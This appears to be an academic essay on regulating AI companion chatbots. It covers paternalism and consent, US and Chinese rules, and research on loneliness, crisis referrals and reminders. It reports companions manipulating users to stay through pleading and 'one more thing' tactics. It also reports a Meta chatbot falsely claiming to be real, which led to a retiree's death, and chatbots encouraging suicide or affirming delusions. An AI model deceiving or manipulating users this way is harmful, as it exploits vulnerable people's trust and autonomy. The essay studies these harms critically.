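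Some people do want that pressure. Suppose the contented 40-year-old likes to be missed, so she picks a jealous persona from a menu that describes it accurately. When it begs her to stay, she is getting what she pays for, and she knows the begging is an act. The operator hasn't deceived her or worked against her wishes. A law against selling her this persona would be impure paternalism, because it would protect her only from her own taste. It could also take away something valuable. One of the young men Chen and Hiniker interviewed has a companion that claims to be autistic like him and to have had a family that hated it. The life story is invented, but he says that being able to relate to each other helps his mental health and is worth the $40 he pays.

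It can be hard to tell such a person from someone who has learned from her companion to want its neediness. The woman who had to keep swearing her love told the interviewers that a companion may need company more than the user does, since it can feel alive only while they are talking. Perhaps she would have thought so anyway, but the belief is very convenient for the company. An operator could reduce the doubt by leaving clingy behaviour off by default and asking users when they sign up, before they are attached, whether they want it. The companion should also stop the behaviour as soon as a user plainly tells it to. A sentence in the terms of service would not count as consent to clingy behaviour, because hardly anyone reads the terms.

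Mill was less certain about people who profit from other people's weaknesses. In *On Liberty* he asked whether someone should be free to run a gambling house, given that gambling itself must be tolerated. He thought the case lay "on the exact boundary line between two principles" and would not decide whether the state could punish the owner while letting the gambler go free. He was firmer about sellers of alcohol, writing that their interest in promoting drunkenness was a real evil and justified restrictions that would otherwise violate liberty. A chatbot operator whose income depends on users' attachment has a similar interest in promoting it. By this reasoning, the state may regulate how the operator cultivates attachment, even in adults, but may not ban the trade outright.

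The philosopher Seana Shiffrin suggests another way to deal with consent. American courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract, meaning one with grossly unfair terms. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a store sold goods on instalments under terms that let it repossess a customer's earlier purchases if she fell behind on the latest one. Critics call the doctrine paternalistic, since the customer agreed to the terms. Shiffrin replies that a judge need not think the customer chose badly. The state may refuse to enforce the contract to avoid helping one person exploit another, much as a decent person might refuse to help a friend collect an extortionate debt.

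Her argument would allow a court to refuse to collect a year's subscription fee from a user who signed up because the companion threatened suicide. It doesn't justify banning the jealous persona, because the state would then be preventing a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer, which goes beyond withholding its help. Refusing to enforce contracts would also make little difference to most operators, which charge the customer's card in advance and seldom need a court.

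### Which clauses the argument explains

Bans on chatbots claiming to be human fit this argument best. Browning (2026) recounts the death of a retiree known as Bue, who had been chatting with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot created by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was real, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address. He fell while trying to catch a train there and died three days later. Bue did not consent to the risk of visiting a woman who didn't exist. A rule that kept the chatbot from lying to him would have protected him from Meta's product without overruling any informed choice. But Washington's ban also applies when an adult asks a chatbot to pretend to be human. That adult isn't deceived, so the state needs another reason to apply the ban in her case.

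Limits on engagement design fit this argument well when the design works against what the user has said she wants. But Washington's and Oregon's legislators may have chosen the wrong target when they prohibited displays of distress, since pleading was among the least effective tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The most effective tactic, "one more thing", involves no distress, praise or romance. Oregon's ban on rewards meant to keep a minor chatting might cover it, if the secret the chatbot offers counts as a reward. Washington's list of techniques doesn't clearly include it.

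The argument explains only part of a crisis protocol. A rule that a company must keep its chatbot from encouraging suicide or describing methods restrains the company from causing harm. But the duty to refer users to a crisis line also covers a man who was already suicidal when he opened the app and whom the chatbot has done nothing to make worse. The operator has not wronged him, so referring him is a rescue, and American law rarely requires one stranger to rescue another.

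An operator has a closer relationship with its users than a stranger does. Companions in Chen and Hiniker's study told users "I'm always here for you", and a company that sells such promises may owe something to a user who relies on them. A duty of loyalty would make that obligation law. But the New York and California protocols apply whether or not the chatbot promised anything, and they protect users whose despair did not begin with the chatbot. Users' impaired choice therefore justifies the protocols more directly than a duty of loyalty does.

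The argument also covers only some reminders. Dworkin did not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalistic, because they only make sellers provide information that a rational buyer would want. A first reminder that the companion is an AI passes that test. Later ones don't correct anything the operator has done, and neither does a break reminder if the companion has been honest and the user just likes talking to it.

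### Why the limits on manipulation stop at 18

If manipulative design is a wrong committed by the company, it is strange that Washington and Oregon prohibit it only for minors. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments were adults with an average age in the forties, and Chen and Hiniker studied people whose relationships began when they were between 18 and 25. The two states' prohibitions would not have protected any of them.

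Consent is one principled reason to ban manipulation of minors but not of adults. A legislature can ignore a 15-year-old's agreement to be manipulated, but the same ban for adults would also prohibit a jealous persona that a 40-year-old had chosen. But that is a reason to give adults a rule they can opt out of, and the states have given them none. A law could require companions to accept an adult's goodbye by default and let anyone who would rather be begged to stay change the setting.

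General consumer law does protect adults. Chen and Hiniker recall that the dating company Match Group used notices such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions, and eventually came under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising. But such law deals best with false statements. A dating site that invents an admirer has lied about a person, but it is harder to say what a user has been misled about when a companion that everyone knows to be software says it will miss her. Product liability law might cover the design itself, but usually only after someone has been injured.

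The most likely explanation for the age limit is political. Huntington (2025), in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*, notes that rules aimed at minors win broader acceptance than rules for adults. Legislators who believed that operators were exploiting everyone would therefore still have had good reason to start with children. That may be politically sensible, but it leaves adults exposed to conduct that the same legislators call manipulative.

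### What operators owe the five users

The operator of the 15-year-old's companion may not plead with her, lie to her or tempt her to stay, and her agreement would be no defence. But if the companion is honest and lets her go, this argument does not justify ending her session after an hour, and the state would have to justify that limit by her immaturity.

The operator must not encourage the 23-year-old to die or tell him how to do it. If its chatbot helped cause his crisis, the operator also owes him help recovering from it, and a hotline number may well not be enough. But if he was already in crisis when he came to the chatbot, a referral would not make up for any wrong the operator had done him.

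For the 50-year-old, the argument would justify more than the laws require. A chatbot that assures him his delusions are true is giving him false information about something that could ruin his life, and he has not knowingly agreed to that. The state could require operators to take reasonable care that their products don't affirm delusions, and could order a recall if they failed.

The 40-year-old is entitled to an honest product that lets her leave when she wants to. She may also buy one that begs her to stay, if she asks for that feature and can turn it off. She wrongs nobody by using it five hours a day, so her use is no reason for the state to interrupt her.

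An operator can let its companion chatbot talk frankly with a terminally ill adult about the end of life without wronging that person. It would wrong them if the chatbot urged them to die or begged them not to leave it. The argument supports rules against both, but not a rule that replaces the conversation with an automatic hotline number.

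## Whether the state may override an adult's free choice

New York and Washington require companion chatbots to interrupt the contented 40-year-old with a notice every three hours. Once she knows what the notices say, the states could defend them only as hard paternalism, by claiming that the interruptions are good for her anyway. American legislators have avoided that claim, but some philosophers make it openly, and China's rules for companion services partly put it into practice.

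### The liberal objection

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the strongest argument against the public interfering in private life is that, when it does, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place." He argued that an ordinary woman knows more about her own feelings and circumstances than an official can, and that the official has to apply a general rule that may not fit her.

Research on companion users gives this argument some support. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, found little evidence for the stereotype that intense users are lonely and have nobody else. Loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and companions often supplement human relationships without replacing them. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, describe seeking connection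 and working out one's identity as exercises of autonomy that a companion can support. Both papers still call for the law to do more, citing concerns about operators' power over attached users.

Some liberals would object to overriding a user's choice even if the state knew better than she did what was good for her. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong describes paternalism as trying to improve someone's life because you think she would handle a decision badly even if she had the relevant facts. This treats her as unable to plan and pursue a life, an ability adults should presume in one another. Seana Shiffrin similarly objects to substituting one's own judgment for another person's on a matter that is hers to decide. A man who hides his wife's credit card because he thinks she is hopeless with money insults her even if she ends up richer. Quong considers paternalism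 presumptively wrong, so a large enough benefit could outweigh the wrong, but being right about what is good for her would not be enough to remove it.

Market liberals worry more about side effects. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* accepts disclosure rules and says a law could reasonably restrict rewards that keep people online. It objects to vague duties, such as the duty of loyalty in North Carolina's bill, because companies that fear liability may overcorrect and make companions harder for people of all ages to use.

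Civil liberties groups have focused on surveillance. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation attacked the GUARD Act, the federal bill to keep minors off AI companions, as a surveillance mandate because every adult would have to prove their age. But not all privacy advocates want less protection for adults, as Oakland Privacy's request to extend SB 1119 showed.

### What monitoring costs users

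A crisis protocol works only if software checks everyone's messages for signs of a crisis. This is less intrusive than it sounds if the check affects only the chatbot's next reply, because the operator's software has to process each message anyway and no additional person learns anything about the user. It is more intrusive if the operator keeps a record that a message was flagged, shows the conversation to an employee or calls a relative.

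New York's protocol requires only detection and a referral. Xin and colleagues want operators to watch for much more, including exclusive dependence and isolation from other people, and to increase protection automatically as a long conversation becomes riskier. The operator would then have to keep assessing how attached the 40-year-old is. If those assessments leaked, they could embarrass her far more than a record that she once saw a hotline number.

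Monitoring can also backfire if it makes people stop confiding. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It Is Never Okay to Talk About Suicide*, asked 66 psychotherapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, and fewer mentioned shame. The study covered only people who had concealed their thoughts, so it cannot show how many patients do. But it suggests that people's willingness to confide depends heavily on what they expect to happen afterward. A user has little reason to fear being shown a hotline number, but she might start hiding suicidal thoughts if disclosing them led to a call to her mother.

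Therapists break confidence in emergencies too, and people still see them. But a therapist normally explains at the start when she would tell someone else what a client has said. A chatbot operator could do the same in two sentences before the first conversation.

### Hard paternalism and seat belts

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that most people want to live long and stay solvent but predictably choose means that defeat those aims. They give too much weight to the present and assume that bad odds apply to someone else. Telling them the facts often does not help, because the mistake lies in how they use the facts. She concludes that the state may remove the bad option if the rule serves people's own long-term aims, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to achieve its purpose. She would ban cigarettes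 on these grounds.

Conly does not think this insults anyone, because everybody makes such mistakes and a rule that binds everybody ranks no one below anyone else. Liberals can reply that legislators have the same biases and will write them into the rules. That is a real danger, but a legislature can spend a year studying evidence about thousands of people, whereas a smoker decides at the moment she wants a cigarette.

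Seat-belt laws are probably the most widely accepted example of hard paternalism. The US road safety agency estimates that a belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45%. Buckling up takes a few seconds, and hardly anyone's plans depend on not doing it. (An unbelted passenger can also crush the person in front, so the laws partly protect others.)

A break reminder is about as small a burden as a seat belt, but nobody has a comparable figure for its benefit. A daily limit is less like a seat belt, because a seat belt lets the driver go wherever she likes, while a one-hour limit would take away four of the five hours the 40-year-old has chosen to spend with the chatbot.

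The 40-year-old's contentment also matters to Conly, who wants to correct only the means people use to reach their goals. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit, so a ban on cigarettes would help them do what they already want. The 40-year-old has no such wish. But laws apply to groups, so if researchers found that most people who spent five hours a day with a companion chatbot were losing friends they wanted to keep, Conly could support a limit that also bound the exceptions, as seat-belt laws bind drivers who never crash.

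Conly rejects perfectionism, in which the state promotes a view of the good life whether or not the people affected share it. A state would be perfectionist if it limited the woman's use simply because it thought human friends were better for her.

### China's rules for adults

China imposes the fullest set of duties toward adult users. Five government agencies issued the final rules on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The table compares the December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) with the final text, as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

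| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| More than two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder every two hours to watch the time |
| Emotional state | Operator must assess users' emotions and dependence | No general duty to assess; operator must respond to extreme moods or signs of dependence that it finds |
| Clear danger of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the chat, and the operator contacts a guardian or emergency contact | Operator intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact; no human takeover |
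| Emergency contacts | Operator must ask minors and older users | Operator must ask all users for necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact |
| Leaving | Companionship services may not obstruct users | No covered service may obstruct users, including by prolonging the conversation |
| Older users | Chatbot may not imitate their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings only |

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the two-hour reminder as applying to users who show signs of dependence, but the provision in the rules covers all continuous use and gives adults no right to switch the reminder off.

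The draft's most intrusive clause had a human take over the conversation. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a crisis could get worse if another person suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. The final rules no longer bring in a stranger, but they may bring in someone the user knows. That may be better for a user with a relative who would come at once, but worse for someone who talks to a chatbot because he cannot talk to his family.

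The rules dropped the general duty to assess users' emotions and require operators to respect privacy, but operators must still identify safety risks promptly, and they can hardly respond to extreme moods without looking for them. They must also keep their chatbots from producing content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes separatism. A liberal has reason to dislike a law that makes companies police the same private conversations for both signs of despair and political content.

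Liberals should welcome the rule on leaving, however, because it enforces the user's own decision to end the chat. It would stop a companion from delaying an adult with "one more thing", the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

Other clauses go beyond what Conly's theory supports. Operators may not pander to users to the point of causing dependence and harming their real relationships, and may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Adults may still have virtual partners, which the rules forbid for minors. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), which used the Chinese draft in its comparison, describes American law as leaving the form and extent of artificial intimacy to the user's rational choice, except in extreme cases such as suicide, and describes China as treating such intimacy as part of a network of social relationships and values that the state should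 protect.

This is closer to perfectionism than to helping people reach their own aims. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that experts fear a broader decline in social connection. That decline does not seem to count as harm to others, because the 40-year-old's neighbours have no right to her company, and she would not wrong them by spending her evenings with a book.

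Companies responded by removing more than the rules required. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes how Doubao and Qwen, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down customized personas on July 15 after ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some users mourned personas that imitated dead relatives or partners. Others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to daily for two years and come to regard as a lover, while some parents were relieved.

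The rules did not ban these personas for adults, but they left companies to judge what counted as sustained emotional interaction. The shutdowns are the overcorrection that ITIF feared from vague duties, although American companies might react less drastically to an American law. Just Security still thinks the United States should treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age, since a product that creates it can do harm without mentioning suicide. The shutdowns affected dependent users but also those who, as Just Security concedes, found harmless comfort in the same kind of product.

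Australia's online safety code largely leaves adults free to use chatbots as they choose. Its main effect on them is an age check before a chatbot can produce restricted material, such as pornography. Fraser and colleagues find the code strong on restricting harmful content and holding companies accountable, but think it could do more about harmful relationships with chatbots.

### Whether a reminder is interference

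Liberals can disagree about reminders. If interference means stopping someone from doing what she wants, a pop-up that she can dismiss barely counts. Quong's definition of paternalism does not require force, so what matters is why the state sends the reminder. The first reminder that a chatbot is an AI implies nothing about the user's judgment, but a notice every three hours to someone who has plainly understood suggests that the state doubts she can manage her own time. On his definition, repetition can therefore make reminders paternalistic even though each one is as easy to dismiss as the first.

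Reminders that the chatbot is not human also change what the user has bought. They don't force her to do anything, but they can spoil the experience, just as a theatre would spoil a play by stopping it every half hour to announce that Hamlet is played by an actor.

Hard paternalists have little reason to favour reminders either. Conly supports bans because she doubts that information and gentle prompts are enough when people reason badly. A pop-up is probably too weak if long sessions seriously harm adults, and it is pointless if they do no harm. Reminders suit legislators who want to help adults without saying that adults choose badly.

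### Whether adults may switch protections off

The two views differ most clearly over whether users can opt out of a protection. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments set helpful defaults and let people opt out easily. A liberal can accept break reminders on those terms, since the user can turn them off. Conly has reason to reject the opt-out, because people who overrate their self-control may be the first to use it. Every American state except New Hampshire requires adult drivers to wear seat belts, whether they want to or not.

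Evidence could narrow this disagreement. If adults who switched their reminders off did no worse than similar adults who kept them, the hard paternalist would have no reason to deny them the choice. If they did much worse, a liberal would have to argue that the right to make one's own mistakes outweighed the harm, which is easier to argue about evenings with a chatbot than about car crashes.

The timing of an opt-out also matters. A user who permanently turns off reminders in the middle of a conversation may only be irritated. If she chose to do without them when calm, as she might choose to set herself a limit, her decision would deserve more respect.

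Crisis detection is harder to make optional, since anyone planning suicide has a reason to turn it off. A liberal could still require the referral, which only the user sees, but let her refuse responses that expose her to others, such as calls to relatives, which China's rules do not let her refuse.

Compulsory monitoring may also send people elsewhere. Just Security found that smaller Chinese apps kept running after the largest platforms shut down their personas. A determined user can also run a freely downloadable model on her own computer, with no operator to detect a crisis or refer her to anyone.

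### The 40-year-old and the terminally ill adult

On the liberal view, a 40-year-old user may turn off further reminders once the operator has told her clearly that her companion is software. The crisis referral can stay on, but nobody should score how attached she is.

A hard paternalist who follows Conly's conditions cannot currently justify a daily limit for her. She is not defeating any of her own aims, and no one has shown that most equally heavy users of companions are defeating theirs. If research found that reminders helped heavy users, he could refuse her request to switch them off. She would lose a few seconds a day, which he would consider justified by the benefit to others.

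A liberal would let the terminally ill adult have the conversation without a referral once the person had explained the situation. Few decisions are more clearly a person's own, and answering a considered question with a hotline number is insulting in the way Quong describes. Alerting relatives would be worse, because the person may have good reasons for not telling them yet.

Conly's conditions also favour allowing the conversation, since refusing it would frustrate the dying person's own aim for little benefit. But many people who type the same words are not terminally ill, and a hard paternalist would write the rule with all of them in mind. The rule could require the chatbot to show everyone the hotline number and then answer the question, which would annoy a dying person only briefly. The liberal would want users to be able to stop the number from appearing again. The hard paternalist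 would probably refuse, because the suicidal 23-year-old could turn it off too.

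## Evidence on who is harmed and whether reminders and referrals help

A state that wants to interrupt adults who are content with their chatbot use, for their own good, needs evidence that companion chatbots harm people like them and that interruptions help. Crisis protocols and limits for minors need less evidence because the choices they override carry less weight, but these measures can still fail or backfire.

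### How many users show signs of distress

The estimates mentioned earlier of suicidal planning, emotional attachment, and psychosis or mania among ChatGPT's weekly users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users belong to more than one group, so the shares cannot be added together.

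Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The 0.15 percent who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent therefore amounted to about 1.2 million people a week.

The audience has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million users in February, and by September the company claimed over a billion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The February update did not give new percentages for users showing these signs. If the share is still 0.15%, about 1.5 million users a week now show them, but the share may have changed because the models and the users have.

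Even the original share of 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI says software sensitive enough to find these rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, a third of the 0.15% would be mistakes. It will also have missed people who hinted at their plans or kept them to themselves. The company did not break the figures down by age, so we cannot tell from them whether minors are more at risk than adults.

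### What the counts leave open

Any service as large as ChatGPT has many suicidal users, so a count of more than a million is not in itself evidence that ChatGPT does harm. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. If ChatGPT's users resemble those adults, and each person who made a plan was planning suicide in five or six weeks of the year, then 0.15% of users would be planning suicide in an average week (0.15 × 52 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 5.6). Five or six weeks is plausible, so OpenAI's figure is compatible with ChatGPT having no effect on suicide. It is also compatible with serious harm, since many people who plan suicide presumably never tell a chatbot.

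The World Health Organization estimates that about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year, or some 1,700 a week, even if the software never influenced anyone. Some of those people will have talked to ChatGPT shortly beforehand. A chat log can be strong evidence about one death, as the plaintiffs in California hope to show, but we cannot infer from the number of lawsuits whether chatbots have raised or lowered the total number of suicides.

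Distressed people also seek out chatbots. If people turn to a companion because they are lonely, a survey will find that its users are lonelier than other people even if the companion helps them. Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot, or by following the same people over time to see whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

### What happened in randomised trials

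*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports one of the largest trials. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but tended to produce less emotional dependence. Voice seemed better than text at first, but its advantage shrank among heavy users.

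People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and this result attracted the most attention. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the lonelier ones may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

The same trial produced clearer evidence about whom people want to confide in. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that after 28 days of personal conversations, participants' preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and their preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Open-ended conversations had a smaller effect, and non-personal ones almost none. Because participants were assigned topics at random, the topic probably caused the difference.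 However, participants were only reporting a preference, and may not have seen their friends any less.

A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people who went without a chatbot. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) later reported that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People assigned to a companion for three weeks may feel much less attached to it than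 people who chose one two years ago, so the trial is reassuring mainly about casual use.

Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately before and after a session with a companion. The session relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching videos. A week of daily sessions produced similar relief. Short-term relief is worth having, but it does not show that a user will be less lonely a year later.

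Researchers at the University of British Columbia had first-year students text every day with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that texting a fellow student reduced loneliness over time, while texting the chatbot did not. The chatbot did appear to ease bad moods, and the university's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026), notes that the study did not find that the chatbot made anyone lonelier. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, pointed out that students have many chances to meet people, so companion chatbots might be more valuable to isolated groups such as elderly adults.

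These trials are also far too small to detect an effect on suicide. If 1.4% of adults make a suicide plan in a year, about 14 people in a group of 981 would do so over twelve months, and fewer would during a four-week trial.

### What happened to users over a year

Two studies followed people for about a year, long enough for attachment to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about twelve months later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and came to use them more for companionship and confide in them more. Continued use was associated with lower well-being. The researchers attributed most of this link to chatbots displacing human company, since heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

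The effect was small. A user whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being as a result of continuing, or less than half a point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. There was no significant direct link between use at the start and well-being a year later.

The evidence for this explanation is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people, chatbot use and final well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and turned to the chatbot for company, which would produce the same pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

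Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed people more often, which makes it easier to see whether isolation or chatbot use came first. They questioned 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over a year (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). At any one time, 26% to 30% reported using chatbots socially. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later.

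If both links were causal, loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. But on a broader measure of social connection, disconnected people turned to chatbots, while chatbot use did not predict less connection later. Folk and Dunn called their analysis exploratory and urged caution. Their study is good evidence that loneliness drives some chatbot use and weaker evidence that chatbot use adds to loneliness.

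### Who gains and who loses

An average effect near zero can hide benefits to some users and harm to others. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which the link between companion use and well-being was most positive among the loneliest. It also cites research linking intensive use, heavy self-disclosure and weak human support to lower well-being. Lonely people may therefore stand to benefit most from companion chatbots and also to be harmed most by them.

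Whether a companion chatbot harms someone may depend on how they use it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, particularly if they had few human ties. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. The survey did not use a random sample, and it took place at a single time, so loneliness could have caused the dependence.

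Some users credit companions with saving their lives. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died or given up on the app. Much of the evidence of harm has similar weaknesses, so it would be unfair to dismiss these 30 people's reports while accepting every account in a complaint.

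Operators cannot easily tell from conversations which users are suffering. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding those that were only role-play. They found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging or letting the chatbot make important judgments, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5% (12 conversations). Some harm would not appear in a transcript, and people who donate their chats may not be typical. Even so, a regulator who counted every sign of overreliance as harm would probably overestimate the harm several times over.

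Romance may not be the best warning sign either. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to look for signs of addiction in Reddit posts about AI companions. Posts about companions acting as coaches or guardians mentioned disruption to daily life more often than posts about romantic partners. Nobody diagnosed the writers, and people who post may have unusual experiences, so this is weak evidence. But it gives legislators a reason to check whether a coach that manages a user's whole life deserves as much attention as a romantic partner.

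There is far less evidence about minors. In US surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, similar shares of teenagers (12%) and adults (10%) used chatbots for emotional support or advice. But in the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 12% of those aged 12 to 17 reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, more than twice the adult rate. A chatbot that gives bad answers to suicidal users will therefore probably give them to a larger share of its teenage users than of its adult users. The MIT and British Columbia trials recruited adults or university students, so they cannot show whether an hour with a companion chatbot affects a 15-year-old differently.

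*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, concludes that studies have documented dependency and displacement in some groups but have not measured how much harm chatbots cause across the population. It finds stronger evidence on therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment and have reduced symptoms in short trials. Those results do not show that ordinary companion chatbots help, because a companion delivers no treatment and may continue a session that a therapeutic chatbot would end.

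### Whether AI-status reminders help

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media scholar Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human may be ineffective or even harmful. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Reminders might also deepen the distress of someone who is already isolated, because a user with nobody else to talk to may find it painful to be told every three hours that the companion isn't a person.

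They wrote an opinion paper and did not test reminders on anyone. They think reminders may help in some contexts. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study how reminders affect dependence and what wording works best.

Experiments show that disclosing that a chatbot is a machine can matter a great deal to people who would otherwise think it was human. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from either a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Unlike most people who open a companion app, these customers had no reason to expect a machine.

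Knowing that a listener is a machine can make people more willing to confide in it. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed that software controlled it were less afraid to disclose personal matters than those who believed that a person did. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) likewise warns that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and self-disclosure, especially among socially anxious people. Reminders that legislators hope will make users more guarded may therefore lead them to disclose more.

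The effect on comfort is less clear. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) told 98 people that they were chatting with either a person or a computer, though a person wrote all the replies. Both groups benefited equally from talking about their feelings. But in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin and colleagues found that a message made people feel less heard if they believed an AI had written it. A reminder might take away some of the comfort the contented 40-year-old values without telling her anything new. Both experiments tested brief contact with an unfamiliar partner, and nobody appears to have published a trial of the repeated notices that New York and Washington require.

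Better timing or wording might help. Frei and Sparzynski suggest limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, and telling users that the companion cannot feel anything or return their affection. Shi and colleagues propose that general assistants notify users when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and warn them at the start that such conversations may change whom they turn to. That warning is easier to defend than a reminder every three hours of something users already know, because it would tell them something they may not know. It could still fail, and a trial comparing it with the present notices would be cheap to run.

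### Break reminders and the evidence from gambling and social media

Operators already use break reminders, so they could easily measure the results. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions in 2025 and has since made them more frequent for teenagers, as it explained in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). It does not appear to have published evidence on whether the reminders shorten sessions or make anyone feel better.

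The closest large-scale test of reminders comes from gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a real gambling site. With a simple message, 0.67% of these long sessions ended immediately, compared with 1.39% when the message also compared the player's behaviour with other people's and addressed common mistaken beliefs. That is about twice the share, but almost 99% of sessions still continued. The study compared different periods and did not assign messages at random, so other changes could have contributed to the difference.

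A forced pause may even make people more eager to return. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues (2016), in *Breaks in Play*, had 141 students play simulated blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Craving to gamble rose after the breaks, and most after the longer one. The result suggests regulators should test a pause before assuming it calms people, though students playing a simulation are not compulsive gamblers.

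Prompting teenagers about their screen time barely reduced their use of TikTok. Internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, reported by NPR in 2024, show that it tested a tool that prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use. Their average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. A companion's break reminder may do as little for the 15-year-old. California's new one-hour session limit, which she cannot dismiss, is much more likely to reduce her use, but it may not improve her life.

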